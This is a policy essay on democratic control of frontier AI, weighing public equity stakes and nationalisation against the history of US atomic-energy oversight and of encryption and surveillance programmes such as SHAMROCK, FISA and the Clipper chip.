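Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have both income from the largest AI companies and control over them. His bill, announced on 2 June, would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on their stock, payable in shares to a new fund (Fortune, 2026). The fund would have voting shares and equal representation on each board, so it could block decisions as well as collect money. Supporters at the LPE Project add that the holding would be large enough for the fund to sell some shares regularly without losing its influence.

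Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that the debate over public stakes is really about whether the public will have a meaningful democratic say while a few companies remake workplaces and public discussion. They note that governments elsewhere commonly own shares in major firms, such as Volkswagen and Renault, and say this limits the movement of jobs abroad. Tucker has called democratic control a bigger reason for public equity than money, in a post quoted in International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026). Wilkins and Tucker do not defend the current deals, and complain that they have involved little or no public debate.

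Their argument is strongest where regulation is weak, because a regulator usually acts on conduct that a law already covers, whereas a director can object to a plan before anyone carries it out. But if the president chooses the director, the president controls the public's votes. The fund then gives one office influence over every leading developer at once, so several of the model's refusers would start deciding alike.

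Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, rejects public equity in every form. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. He thinks both assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. Officials who co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms deserved support and which technical approaches to develop, and he expects competition, innovation and free speech to suffer. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

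The Intel calls give some support to Thierer's warning about favouritism. But his category of soft nationalisation is too broad, because it covers both a fund that only collects dividends and one that holds board seats. A passive fund would not have to choose technologies, though it would still profit when the government's policies raised the companies' share prices.

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, make that incentive their main objection. (The first author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) They expect public ownership to encourage a government to remove regulation, suppress competition and promote AI even where it is inappropriate. They argue that the large stakes Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns in oil companies have inhibited the Norwegian government from acting on climate change, without making the companies greener. The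 example is suggestive, but Norway depended on oil revenue long before its fund bought any shares, so the shares may not be the cause.

They would therefore pursue income and control separately. Taxes, for example on data centres' energy use, would raise the money. Public institutions would also build their own models, which private models would have to match or exceed to win business. Switzerland has made a start with Apertus, a model that performs well below the leading commercial systems but is much more transparent. A tax gives the state some interest in the industry's growth, but a general tax on energy does not tie public finances to one company's share price. A public model also gives agencies an alternative when a private supplier turns them down or when they do not want to use that supplier.

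The government's shareholdings also need dedicated oversight. By July 2026 the administration had made about 30 equity or similar deals, worth $26.7 billion when announced, and Roytburg found no consolidated government record of them. Only one of the four agencies involved had clear statutory authority to own equity. When Congress created a $700 billion rescue fund during the 2008 financial crisis, it added a special inspector general, an oversight panel and regular audits. Even with these safeguards, the inspector general told Congress in 2009 that taxpayers were not learning what the recipients did with the money.

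### Full nationalisation

Palantir's Alex Karp predicts the complete state takeover that Ackerman calls for, regardless of which smaller proposal succeeds first. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, has warned against nationalisation and called Senator Sanders' proposal for government equity a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

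Nationalisation would give the state income and control, and would end private domination (dominium) by AI executives. It would also make the state the developer, main customer and regulator, so no one in any of these roles would be independent enough to refuse the others. Courts and legislators could still refuse if they knew what was happening.

Michaels's argument gives nationalisation some unexpected support, however. Engineers in a public laboratory could have civil service protection, which a contractor's engineers lack. If that protection held, the public engineers might find it easier to refuse an illegal order than the staff of a company that depends on government contracts.

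## How did democracies govern atomic energy?

From 1946, the United States came close to nationalising atomic energy. The government owned the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs and reactors, and hired private contractors to produce it. A congressional committee with unusual powers oversaw the programme. This arrangement lasted about thirty years, and enough of its papers are now public to show how accountable it was.

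### Paying for a bomb without knowing it

A few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, so Aschenbrenner's remark that Congress did not know about it is slightly too strong. Robert Patterson (1945), a senior War Department official, wrote that the money came from funds for the Army's engineers and for speeding up production. He and General George Marshall had testified about the project off the record, and officials had told a House subcommittee about it "in a general way". According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, eight legislators knew what they were funding when Congress approved $800 million in 1944. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about one of the plants in 1943 and dropped the matter at the secretary of war's request.

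Everyone else in Congress voted for the money too, so the project had legal authority. But members could not approve or reject a bomb they had never heard of. The war was a good reason for this, since a debate would have alerted Germany. That reason disappeared in 1945, but the methods survived. Aftergood (2014) lists hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress among the practices that later secret programmes took from the Manhattan Project. (The secrecy was leaky even so. The project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations.)

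### The settlement of 1946

After World War II, the Truman administration first supported a War Department bill that would have kept atomic energy close to the military. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a history of congressional oversight of atomic energy, explains that the White House reconsidered, partly because the bill made it hard for a president to dismiss the people in charge. Senator Brien McMahon's alternative became the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians whom the president could remove.

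The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government control over the production, ownership and use of fissile material. The Atomic Energy Commission hired contractors for most of the work. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The state owned nearly everything in this partnership with industry. Under President Truman, the Commission also kept almost all the finished bombs, because officials feared the armed forces might use them too early, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The military took custody of the bombs under President Eisenhower but still needed presidential authority to use them.

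The Act also created a category of secret called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would be safe. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, without the usual decision by an official to classify it. On a literal reading, the rule applied even to a private citizen who had never seen a government document.

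Congress set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, to oversee the Commission. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and every bill on atomic energy went to the committee. Congress hardly debated the committee. Members talked mostly about patents and the interests of private business, although Representative Clare Boothe Luce complained of the Commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers".

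### The hydrogen bomb

The new system's first major test came in autumn 1949, after the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb. Some American scientists and officials wanted an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", which would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

The Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. They unanimously opposed an all-out effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six members thought the United States should pledge never to build the weapon, while Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted to make that pledge only if the Soviet Union did the same. The advisers also wanted the government to declassify enough information for a public statement of policy. The statement would explain the scale of destruction and the lack of peaceful uses, but leave out how to ignite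 the bomb. The advisers, who were among the people who best understood the secret, thought officials could separate the dangerous details from the facts that citizens needed.

In 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb at that time. In a memorandum their chairman sent to the president, the commissioners still agreed that public discussion "is necessary, and is desirable" (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*). They said the general principles were so well known that discussing them would give away no secrets. They expected that, without a statement from the president, the debate would be based on conjecture, leaks and "politically motivated or inflammatory utterances".

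A leak had already happened. On 1 November Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, appeared on a television programme about whether there was too much atomic secrecy. He argued that there was not, because scientists were longing to reveal that they were working on a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Hardly anyone noticed until the Washington Post put the story on its front page on 18 November. Wellerstein (2021), in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*, thinks the senator was simply rambling to win an argument.

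The public had about ten weeks to discuss the hydrogen bomb before the decision, but it did not have the advisers' report or an official account of the facts. Congress never voted on whether to build the bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had told the Commission to continue work on "all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb (Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*). A top-secret directive of the same day barred officials from releasing any more information about the bomb without Truman's approval.

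According to Lilienthal's diary, Truman told him that talk in Congress and elsewhere had left no alternative to going ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably forced the president's hand. But Truman may have been letting Lilienthal down gently, since Lilienthal had just lost the argument. The president also faced pressure from the Joint Committee regardless of the leak. Still, the episode is a warning about partial openness. People learned from the leak that an enormously powerful weapon might be possible, but not why Oppenheimer's committee thought the country would be better off without it.

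A fuller debate might not have changed the result. The public and Congress strongly favoured the bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953. But Truman would at least have had to answer his own advisers' objections in public. The only legislators with full access were pressing him to proceed. The commissioners reported that a subcommittee had come away from visits to Berkeley and Los Alamos "with enthusiasm for an immediate program, at highest priority".

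### Selling the atom and policing it

Congress opened atomic energy to private industry in 1954. By then the United States no longer had a monopoly to protect, and Republicans on the Joint Committee had long wanted private companies to own and develop nuclear facilities, according to *Atomic Energy Acts*. Companies could now obtain licences for reactors, but they had to use government-owned fuel until Congress permitted private ownership in 1964. In 1957 Congress limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident and promised public money for part of the damages. Private insurers had been unwilling to cover the whole risk.

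U.S. Congress' *Public Law 703* (1954) also provided for hearings and judicial review of licensing decisions, so people outside the government and the industry could finally challenge those decisions. From January 1972 to July 1973, the Commission held public hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to stop a reactor core from melting when it loses its normal water supply. Critics of nuclear power cross-examined the Commission's own experts and found that some of them shared the critics' doubts. The experts had less reason to voice those doubts when only their employer was asking.

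The US Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it had to encourage companies to build reactors and also decide whether those reactors were safe. Strict safety rules made reactors more expensive and utilities less likely to order them, so regulating well could make the Commission appear to be failing at promotion. In 1974 President Ford signed a law that abolished the Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency took over research, development and weapons.

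### The Joint Committee: controller or advocate?

The Joint Committee was probably the most powerful congressional committee in American history. It had about 20 staff, while most standing committees could have only ten. From 1951 it could hold up certain Commission decisions for 30 days while Congress considered blocking them. When the two houses disagreed on one of its bills, its own members negotiated the compromise.

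The Joint Committee was also far better informed than the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington sat on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971.

The committee used this power vigorously. When Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman in the mid-1950s, withheld information on the grounds that he also advised the president in confidence, Senator Clinton Anderson led a long fight against him. Strauss declined another term, and the committee approved his successor, John McCone, only after he promised to follow its view of how to run the Commission. McCone later sided with the committee against Eisenhower's budget policies.

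This was accountability of the strongest kind by Bovens's definition, since the committee could question the Commission, judge it and impose consequences on it. But the committee mostly criticised the Commission for moving too slowly. According to a 1961 study by Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, which the Congressional Research Service quotes at length, the committee was fairly passive until late 1949. It then began urging a "willing but cautious" Commission to expand its programmes, and from 1955 tried to speed up civilian nuclear power. It also defended the Commission from other legislators, such as the House members who controlled its funding.

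The committee therefore both controlled the programme and became its advocate. Its members could do both because they shared a belief in nuclear power, which Green and Rosenthal call the committee's "positive sense of mission". They also helped make many of the decisions. One member, Craig Hosmer, said in 1960 that he sometimes could not tell which matters were for the committee to decide and which were for the Commission. The committee was therefore badly placed to judge policies it had helped to choose, and no other committee knew enough to judge them.

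The committee can be defended in part, because its members had won elections, many voters liked the idea of cheap nuclear electricity, and a legislature is entitled to want more of a technology. Regulatory capture also explains only part of the committee's behaviour. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", but its enthusiasm for weapons dated back to 1949, when there was not yet much of a private nuclear industry. The military also had influence. Symington was shocked at how much Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, could get from the committee and its staff.

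Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977 and divided its work among several other committees. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested a joint intelligence committee on the same model. The Senate did not include the idea in its oversight reforms that October.

### Experiments on people

The Joint Committee had a legal right to know what the Commission was doing. Yet the fullest public account of the government's radiation experiments came only in 1995. It came from an advisory committee that President Clinton had appointed in 1994, after newspapers identified some of the victims.

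The advisers examined the period from 1944 to 1974. In some of the worst cases, doctors working with the atomic programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947 to see how the body handled it. Almost none of the patients appear to have given valid consent. In April 1947 a Commission official ordered staff to withhold documents on human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits, reasons unrelated to stopping an enemy from building a bomb.

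The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments had to decide what ethical standards applied at the time of the experiments and whether the experiments met them. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the final report's judgement that the radiation probably did less damage than the secrecy and later dishonesty. That judgement was little comfort to the people who had been injured. It also rests on incomplete information and compares physical injury with a loss of trust, which nobody can measure on the same scale.

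Clinton apologised in October 1995, and the government compensated some of the families. This was a form of accountability, because a body independent of the original programme examined the records, judged the conduct and obtained consequences. But many of the doctors, officials and patients had died by then, so taxpayers bore most of the consequences.

### A magazine and the "H-bomb secret"

In 1979 the magazine The Progressive planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced it together from unclassified sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, and he wanted to show that secrecy was suppressing debate about the weapons programme. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that the article contained information that was Restricted Data regardless of its source.

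Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March, according to his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), and issued a longer injunction later that month. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but a mistaken ruling against the government might lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes him as seeing "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" of the bomb's construction.

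Oppenheimer's committee had drawn a similar line between technical details and public policy thirty years earlier. But the judge's method of comparing the harm from each possible mistake would let the government win almost any such case just by describing a catastrophe, because if the feared harm is large enough, it outweighs free speech even at a tiny probability. The court needed a realistic estimate of how much the article would help someone build a bomb, and the government's experts had the best access to the evidence.

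The injunction lasted about six months. Other newspapers published the information, the government gave up, and the appeal court lifted the order on 28 September. The Progressive ran the article unchanged in its November issue, although Morland had by then found some errors in it, and complained that the government's attempt to suppress it had disclosed far more technical information than the article did. The case ended there, so no higher court decided whether the government can lawfully use the "born secret" doctrine to silence someone who works out a secret alone.

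### Democracy or guardianship

In a 1953 essay, the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). He developed the argument in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985).

Dahl contrasts democracy with guardianship, the idea, dating back to Plato, that an expert and virtuous few should rule. Democracies routinely delegate technical decisions, which is harmless enough if citizens can set the terms and take the power back. But if citizens don't know enough to set the terms, he argues, they have "alienated" their authority, or given it away. Elections continue while guardians make the crucial decisions. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy* quotes Dahl as saying that, with nuclear weapons, it is unclear how people could recapture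 "a control that in fact we have never had".

Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from the book, denies that guardians could be good enough to make guardianship worth having. Whether to threaten a city to prevent a war is a moral question, and a career in missile design does not qualify anyone to answer it. Experts also make mistakes outside their specialities. Strategists put several warheads on each missile despite warnings that the Soviet Union would do the same, and the Pentagon later proposed that both sides return to single warheads. As late as 1982, the warning centre for North American air defence had no reliable emergency power supply.

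His most original argument concerns risk. He borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease will kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody, so it also saves 200 on average. Most people choose the first. When researchers describe the same options differently, most people choose the second, and sophisticated respondents change their minds as often as naive ones.

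Nuclear strategy involves harder choices of the same type. Suppose one strategy makes war unlikely, but a war would kill almost everyone in the country. Another makes war more likely, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. If war is four times as likely under the second strategy, the expected number of deaths is about the same. Experts might help estimate those probabilities roughly, but they have no special authority on whether to accept a small risk of losing almost everyone to avoid a larger risk of losing a quarter of the population.

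Ordinary voters were just as inconsistent as the experts, so the psychological findings weaken the experts' claim to rule without showing that the public would choose better. Dahl defends public control on other grounds. He argues that rulers whom nobody can remove tend to abuse their power, and that citizens learn to make responsible choices by making them. He also concedes that American officials are not full guardians, because they remain under some political control. The Foreign Policy In Focus article calls his ideas for involving citizens "tweaking" and argues for abolishing the weapons instead.

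Sterre van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025) distinguishes between limits on democratic control that come from nuclear weapons themselves and limits that governments chose. A president who sees missiles coming may have only minutes to respond, which leaves no time for a vote. But a 1985 American estimate allowed two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first after a Soviet attack on Europe. She argues that governments could avoid much of the secrecy and the concentration of power in one person by changing their strategy, but that they could not slow a nuclear war or give a vote to the foreigners it would kill. By this test, little about the hydrogen bomb decision had to be secret. The advisers expected development to take years, and the commissioners said a debate would reveal nothing important.

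### Britain, Sweden and Japan

**Britain** had no equivalent of the Joint Committee. In October 1957 a fire at Windscale, where reactors made plutonium for British bombs, released radioactive iodine, and officials banned milk from an area of 500 square kilometres. A committee under the physicist William Penney interviewed 37 people and produced its findings within about two weeks of the accident, according to the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

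On 8 November the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, promised MPs "the fullest possible information" and presented a White Paper containing what he called a "less technical version" of the report (Macmillan, 1957, *HC Deb 08 November 1957*). Cabinet papers released in 1988 showed that he had ordered a rewrite and told ministers that publishing the original would not be in the public interest. *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* (Los Angeles Times) reported that officials also tried to get back every copy of the original. *Windscale accident papers released* (Taylor, 1988) reported that the rewrite followed warnings about public confidence in the nuclear industry. Macmillan was also trying to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States, which the American Act of 1946 had largely cut off.

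MPs could infer from Macmillan's description that a more technical version existed, so the description was not exactly a lie, but they could not know why he had held that version back. When an MP asked in 1986 when the full report had been published, the minister replied with details of the White Papers (Goodlad (1986), in *HC Deb 08 May 1986*). Parliament could question ministers freely throughout those three decades, but ministers decided what information it received.

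**Sweden** asked its voters. After an accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in 1979, the parties agreed to hold an advisory referendum on nuclear power in March 1980. The ballot offered three options:

| Option | Share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Line 1: finish and use up to 12 reactors, then phase them out as electricity needs allowed | 18.9% |
| Line 2: the same, with more energy saving and public ownership of major power plants | 39.1% |
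| Line 3: no new reactors, and close the six in operation within ten years | 38.7% |

All three options in Sweden's 1980 nuclear referendum ended in a phase-out, so voters who wanted to keep nuclear power indefinitely had no option that matched their view. No single option won a majority, but the two slower ones together won a clear majority. Some ballots were blank. Parliament chose 2010 as the closing date and later abandoned it. Two reactors had closed by 2005, and in 2010 parliament voted to allow replacements for the others.

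The country later changed its mind, but it did so openly, as a democracy can, so the referendum was not a failure. The vote also shows that citizens can have a say on a difficult technology without understanding reactor physics, because the question was how long to live with the risk. The weakness was that party leaders wrote the options and could argue afterwards about what voters had meant by their choice.

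**Japan**'s nuclear safety agency belonged to the economics ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The United States had tried to end the same conflict of interest in 1974. After a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, parliament set up an independent commission, the first in Japan's constitutional history. The commission had legal powers to obtain documents, interviewed more than 1,100 people and broadcast its hearings.

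Its July 2012 report called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. Regulators had earlier told operators that they did not need to plan for a long power failure and then asked them to justify that decision, a reliance on companies that leaves an agency's power to inspect of little use.

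In his preface to the English edition, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, the commission's chairman, also blamed habits of obedience in Japanese culture. Critics replied that blaming a culture excuses individuals. The commission's evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that officials anywhere may be slow to demand expensive precautions from an industry their own ministry wants to expand.

### What carries over to AI

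The history supports Dubach's point that governments could restrict the bomb by controlling its materials. Plutonium takes large reactors and chemical plants to produce, inspectors can account for it by weight, and in 1946 the government owned all of it. Companies, by contrast, build AI mostly with private money and sell it to hundreds of millions of people. AI's closest equivalent to fissile material is the advanced computer chip, which only a few factories can make. But chips have many ordinary uses, and keeping count of them does not enable a state to recover a stolen model.

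Congress's power over money is also weaker with AI. It could have halted the atomic programme by refusing to pay for it, but a leading AI company could lose every government contract and still have customers. A committee with the Joint Committee's right to information would also see less, because the Atomic Energy Commission had most of the important facts in its own files, while CAISI has what companies agree to show it.

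A "born secret" rule for AI would be even harder to enforce than the Restricted Data rule, because thousands of researchers outside government publish work on AI. The Progressive case suggests that it is hard to suppress even what one determined amateur can work out.

The institutional lessons apply better to AI because they concern people's incentives more than physics. An agency that wants an industry to grow will find it hard to be strict with it. This applies to the Commerce Department, which promotes exports of American AI and houses CAISI, though CAISI tests models and does not license them. Legislators who alone have access to a programme's secrets can become its most devoted supporters, even without a bribe or a campaign donation. Giving outsiders the right to question experts in public, as in the 1972 reactor hearings, can reveal doubts that the experts' employer has little reason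 to mention.

Citizens can also test released AI models themselves, which they could never do with a reactor. Anyone can try a chatbot and publish its mistakes, so the public depends less on official guardians. With unreleased models, people are closer to the position of Americans in 1949, who could argue about the hydrogen bomb but had to rely on a senator on television for the experts' assessment of it.

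## How did democracies govern encryption and the interception of messages?

In the United States, private companies owned the telegraph offices, telephone exchanges and computers that carried people's messages, so intelligence agencies that wanted to read the messages had to get them from the companies. Once companies began selling encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it, the agencies also wanted a way to unscramble it. Frontier AI resembles this history more than it resembles atomic energy, because companies again hold what the state wants, whereas the government owned its plutonium.

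### Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, military censors could see every international telegram. On 18 August 1945, as the war was ending, the Army sent two men to New York to ask the three main international telegraph companies to keep supplying copies of foreign governments' messages. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate thirty years later, reconstructed the talks from Army documents.

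An ITT official "very definitely and finally refused" to help the Army intercept messages. A Western Union vice-president agreed to help unless the attorney general ruled the interception illegal. Army representatives then suggested to ITT that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT's president gave in the same day, on condition that the attorney general found the programme legal, and RCA's president was willing to take part on similar terms.

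The companies had good reason to worry, because the Communications Act of 1934 prohibited them from divulging messages and their lawyers all advised them to refuse. The committee found no record that the attorney general gave the assurance the companies wanted, but by October 1945 all three were taking part.

In 1947 the companies demanded assurances from the president as well. Defense Secretary James Forrestal, who said he spoke for President Truman, promised ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The following June his office asked Congress to amend the 1934 Act so that agencies could lawfully obtain foreign governments' messages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the amendment in a closed session, though not unanimously. Officials might well have won a vote in the full Senate, but they preferred to go without legal authority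 rather than ask for it in public. Forrestal's representative then told the committee's chairman that the department did not want "an airing of the whole matter on the Floor of the Senate", and the bill went no further.

Forrestal's successor repeated the assurances in 1949, and nobody the committee interviewed knew of any later ones. The NSA inherited the programme in 1952. Louis Tordella, its deputy director from 1958 to 1974, believed that no president after Truman knew about it. He told committee lawyer Snider (1999), whose *Unlucky SHAMROCK* describes the investigation, that he sometimes went years without hearing about it himself. The few company executives who knew about it assumed that somebody had once approved it, and none could remember asking what the NSA did with the telegrams.

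The NSA's use of the telegrams changed when RCA and ITT moved to magnetic tape in the 1960s. The agency could then sort them by computer and pick out those of Americans whose names were on "watch lists" from other agencies. Many of these people had merely protested against government policy. By 1973 the FBI alone had listed more than 600 people and organisations. In the programme's last few years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies had agreed to help the government read foreign governments' messages, but they made no new agreement to cover the surveillance of their own customers.

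In 1973 the government dropped a criminal case rather than reveal details of the watch lists to the court. Fear of another such case and a 1972 Supreme Court ruling against wiretapping domestic groups without a warrant helped persuade the NSA to end the lists that autumn, but the agency kept collecting the telegrams.

### How the Senate found out

The two Senate committees that funded the NSA each had one staff member cleared for its secrets, and Snider found that neither staff member knew of anything worrying. In May 1975 he got a lead from a file of CIA employees' recollections of past abuses, which mentioned an office in New York for copying telegrams. The defense secretary ended SHAMROCK that month. The NSA put off the committee's questions until The New York Times published part of the story in August, then offered a briefing to explain its side.

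The investigators disagreed about whether to name the companies. Snider wanted to leave the names out because the companies had acted from patriotism, had apparently received nothing in return, and might face lawsuits that would discourage others from helping. The chief counsel, Frederick Schwarz, replied that the companies had a duty to protect their customers' privacy. President Ford telephoned senators to ask them not to publish, and his attorney general appealed to them in person, but the committee's chairman, Frank Church, still read the report into the public record on 6 November 1975. Schwarz had the better argument, since customers cannot hold a company to its duty unless they know which company broke it.

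Exposure embarrassed the companies, but prosecutors charged nobody. Antiwar activists sued, and in 1978 a federal appeals court held that the government could refuse even to confirm whether it had intercepted their messages. Congress made the lasting changes by setting up permanent intelligence committees and passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978.

### A secret court and a way around it

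FISA requires the government to get a court order before it wiretaps someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. Officials must generally show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears the applications, and normally only the government appears before it. Its orders are classified.

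The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, so critics called it a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge replied in 2013 that about a quarter of the applications in a recent three-month period had changed substantially after judges asked questions about them. The rejection rate therefore understates the court's scrutiny, though outsiders could not see what the changes were.

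After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without going to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. A few members of Congress, the court's presiding judge and the telephone companies knew about the programme. The companies cooperated, relying on written assurances that the president had approved it. USA Today reported in 2006 that one company, Qwest, had refused a related request for customers' call records. The public learned of the wiretapping in December 2005 from The New York Times, which had held the story for about a year at the administration's request.

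The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued AT&T the next month in *Hepting v. AT&T*. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, had given it documents about a locked room in San Francisco to which the company was sending a copy of its internet traffic. The government intervened and argued that the case would expose state secrets. Judge Vaughn Walker let it proceed, reasoning that AT&T's cooperation was already widely known.

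Congress then changed the law in July 2008 to require courts to dismiss such a case if the attorney general certified that the company had received a written assurance that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president. The judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certificate, but not whether the programme had been lawful. Walker dismissed *Hepting* in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2012.

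Supporters of immunity repeated Tordella's argument from 1975 that companies which help in good faith should not suffer for the government's mistakes, and added that customers could still sue the government. But the main suit against the NSA ended in 2022, also because of state secrecy, without a ruling on whether the programme was lawful. Congress had given AT&T the protection that Forrestal could not promise earlier communications companies. The open vote gave immunity democratic authority, but immunity also closed the only forum in which a company would have had to explain itself to its customers.

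### The disclosures of 2013

At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not. Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was false, but he could not lawfully say why.

Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. One was a court order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over records of all its customers' calls, including the numbers and times but not the conversations. The surveillance court had approved such orders since 2006. The statute allowed orders for records "relevant" to an investigation, and the court had accepted that everybody's records were relevant.

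Judges had approved this programme and the intelligence committees knew about it, so it was much better authorised than SHAMROCK. But voters could not tell from the statute how the surveillance court interpreted it. In May 2015 a federal appeals court, after hearing both sides, ruled that the statute had never permitted the collection. Congress ended it a few weeks later with a law under which telephone companies kept the records and the government had to ask for particular ones. The surveillance court gained a panel of outside lawyers who could argue against the government, and officials had to publish its important opinions in some form. Clapper stayed in office until 2017. Prosecutors charged Snowden with espionage, and he went to live in Russia.

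### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked for an encryption method that businesses and government offices could share. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard in 1977, after the NSA had reviewed it. According to a partly declassified NSA history, the agency pressed IBM to cut the key, the secret number that unlocks a message, from 64 binary digits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each digit removed halves the number of keys a codebreaker must try, so the compromise made a search 256 times easier. Two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day.

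Critics also suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the standard's substitution tables, because IBM would not explain how it had chosen them. But around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new codebreaking method and found that the tables resisted it remarkably well. IBM's Don Coppersmith later explained that the designers had known of the method in 1974 and kept it secret after talking to the NSA.

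However, the critics were right about the key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. Researchers could eventually settle both disputes because the standard was public, even though the reasons behind it were not.

### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a chip, called Clipper, that would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the police listen with legal authority. It relied on key escrow, meaning that a third party keeps a copy of the key:

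1. Every chip had a serial number and its own 80-digit binary key, *K*. Officials split the key into two parts, *A* and *B*, such that *K* = *A* ⊕ *B*. (The symbol ⊕ means comparing the parts digit by digit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match.) NIST kept one part and the Treasury Department the other. Neither part alone gave any information about *K*.
2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh session key and used it to scramble the conversation.
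3. Each chip also transmitted a short access field. This contained the session key, locked with *K*, along with the serial number and a 16-digit checksum that let the receiving chip confirm that the field was genuine.
4. Police who intercepted the call read the serial number, asked the two agencies for *A* and *B*, rebuilt *K*, and used it to recover the session key.

NIST invited comments on the proposal, and almost all of the 300 or so it received were hostile. The encryption method was classified, so buyers could not examine it. Both agencies holding the keys belonged to the executive branch. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls American officials could decrypt. The scheme was also voluntary, so criminals could use other encryption.

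The administration tried to answer the first objection by inviting five outside experts to study the secret method, and they reported no significant risk that anyone would soon break it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T who needed only a device to experiment on, found a flaw in a different part of the system. The receiving chip checked each access field with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate access fields at random until the chip accepted one. This took about 42 minutes on average with Blaze's equipment, and it gave the user strong encryption that the police could not unlock.

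The government adopted Clipper for its own use, but hardly anyone else bought it. By 1996 officials had moved on to other escrow plans, which also failed.

### Secrets in the policy debate

Defenders of Clipper sometimes implied that critics would change their minds if they knew what the agencies knew. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, tested this claim at Congress's request. Thirteen of the sixteen members of its committee received security clearances and classified briefings. In its 1996 report, the committee concluded that the country could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified information, which mattered for particular operations but was not essential to understanding the broad choices. The committee also recommended that no law bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption at home.

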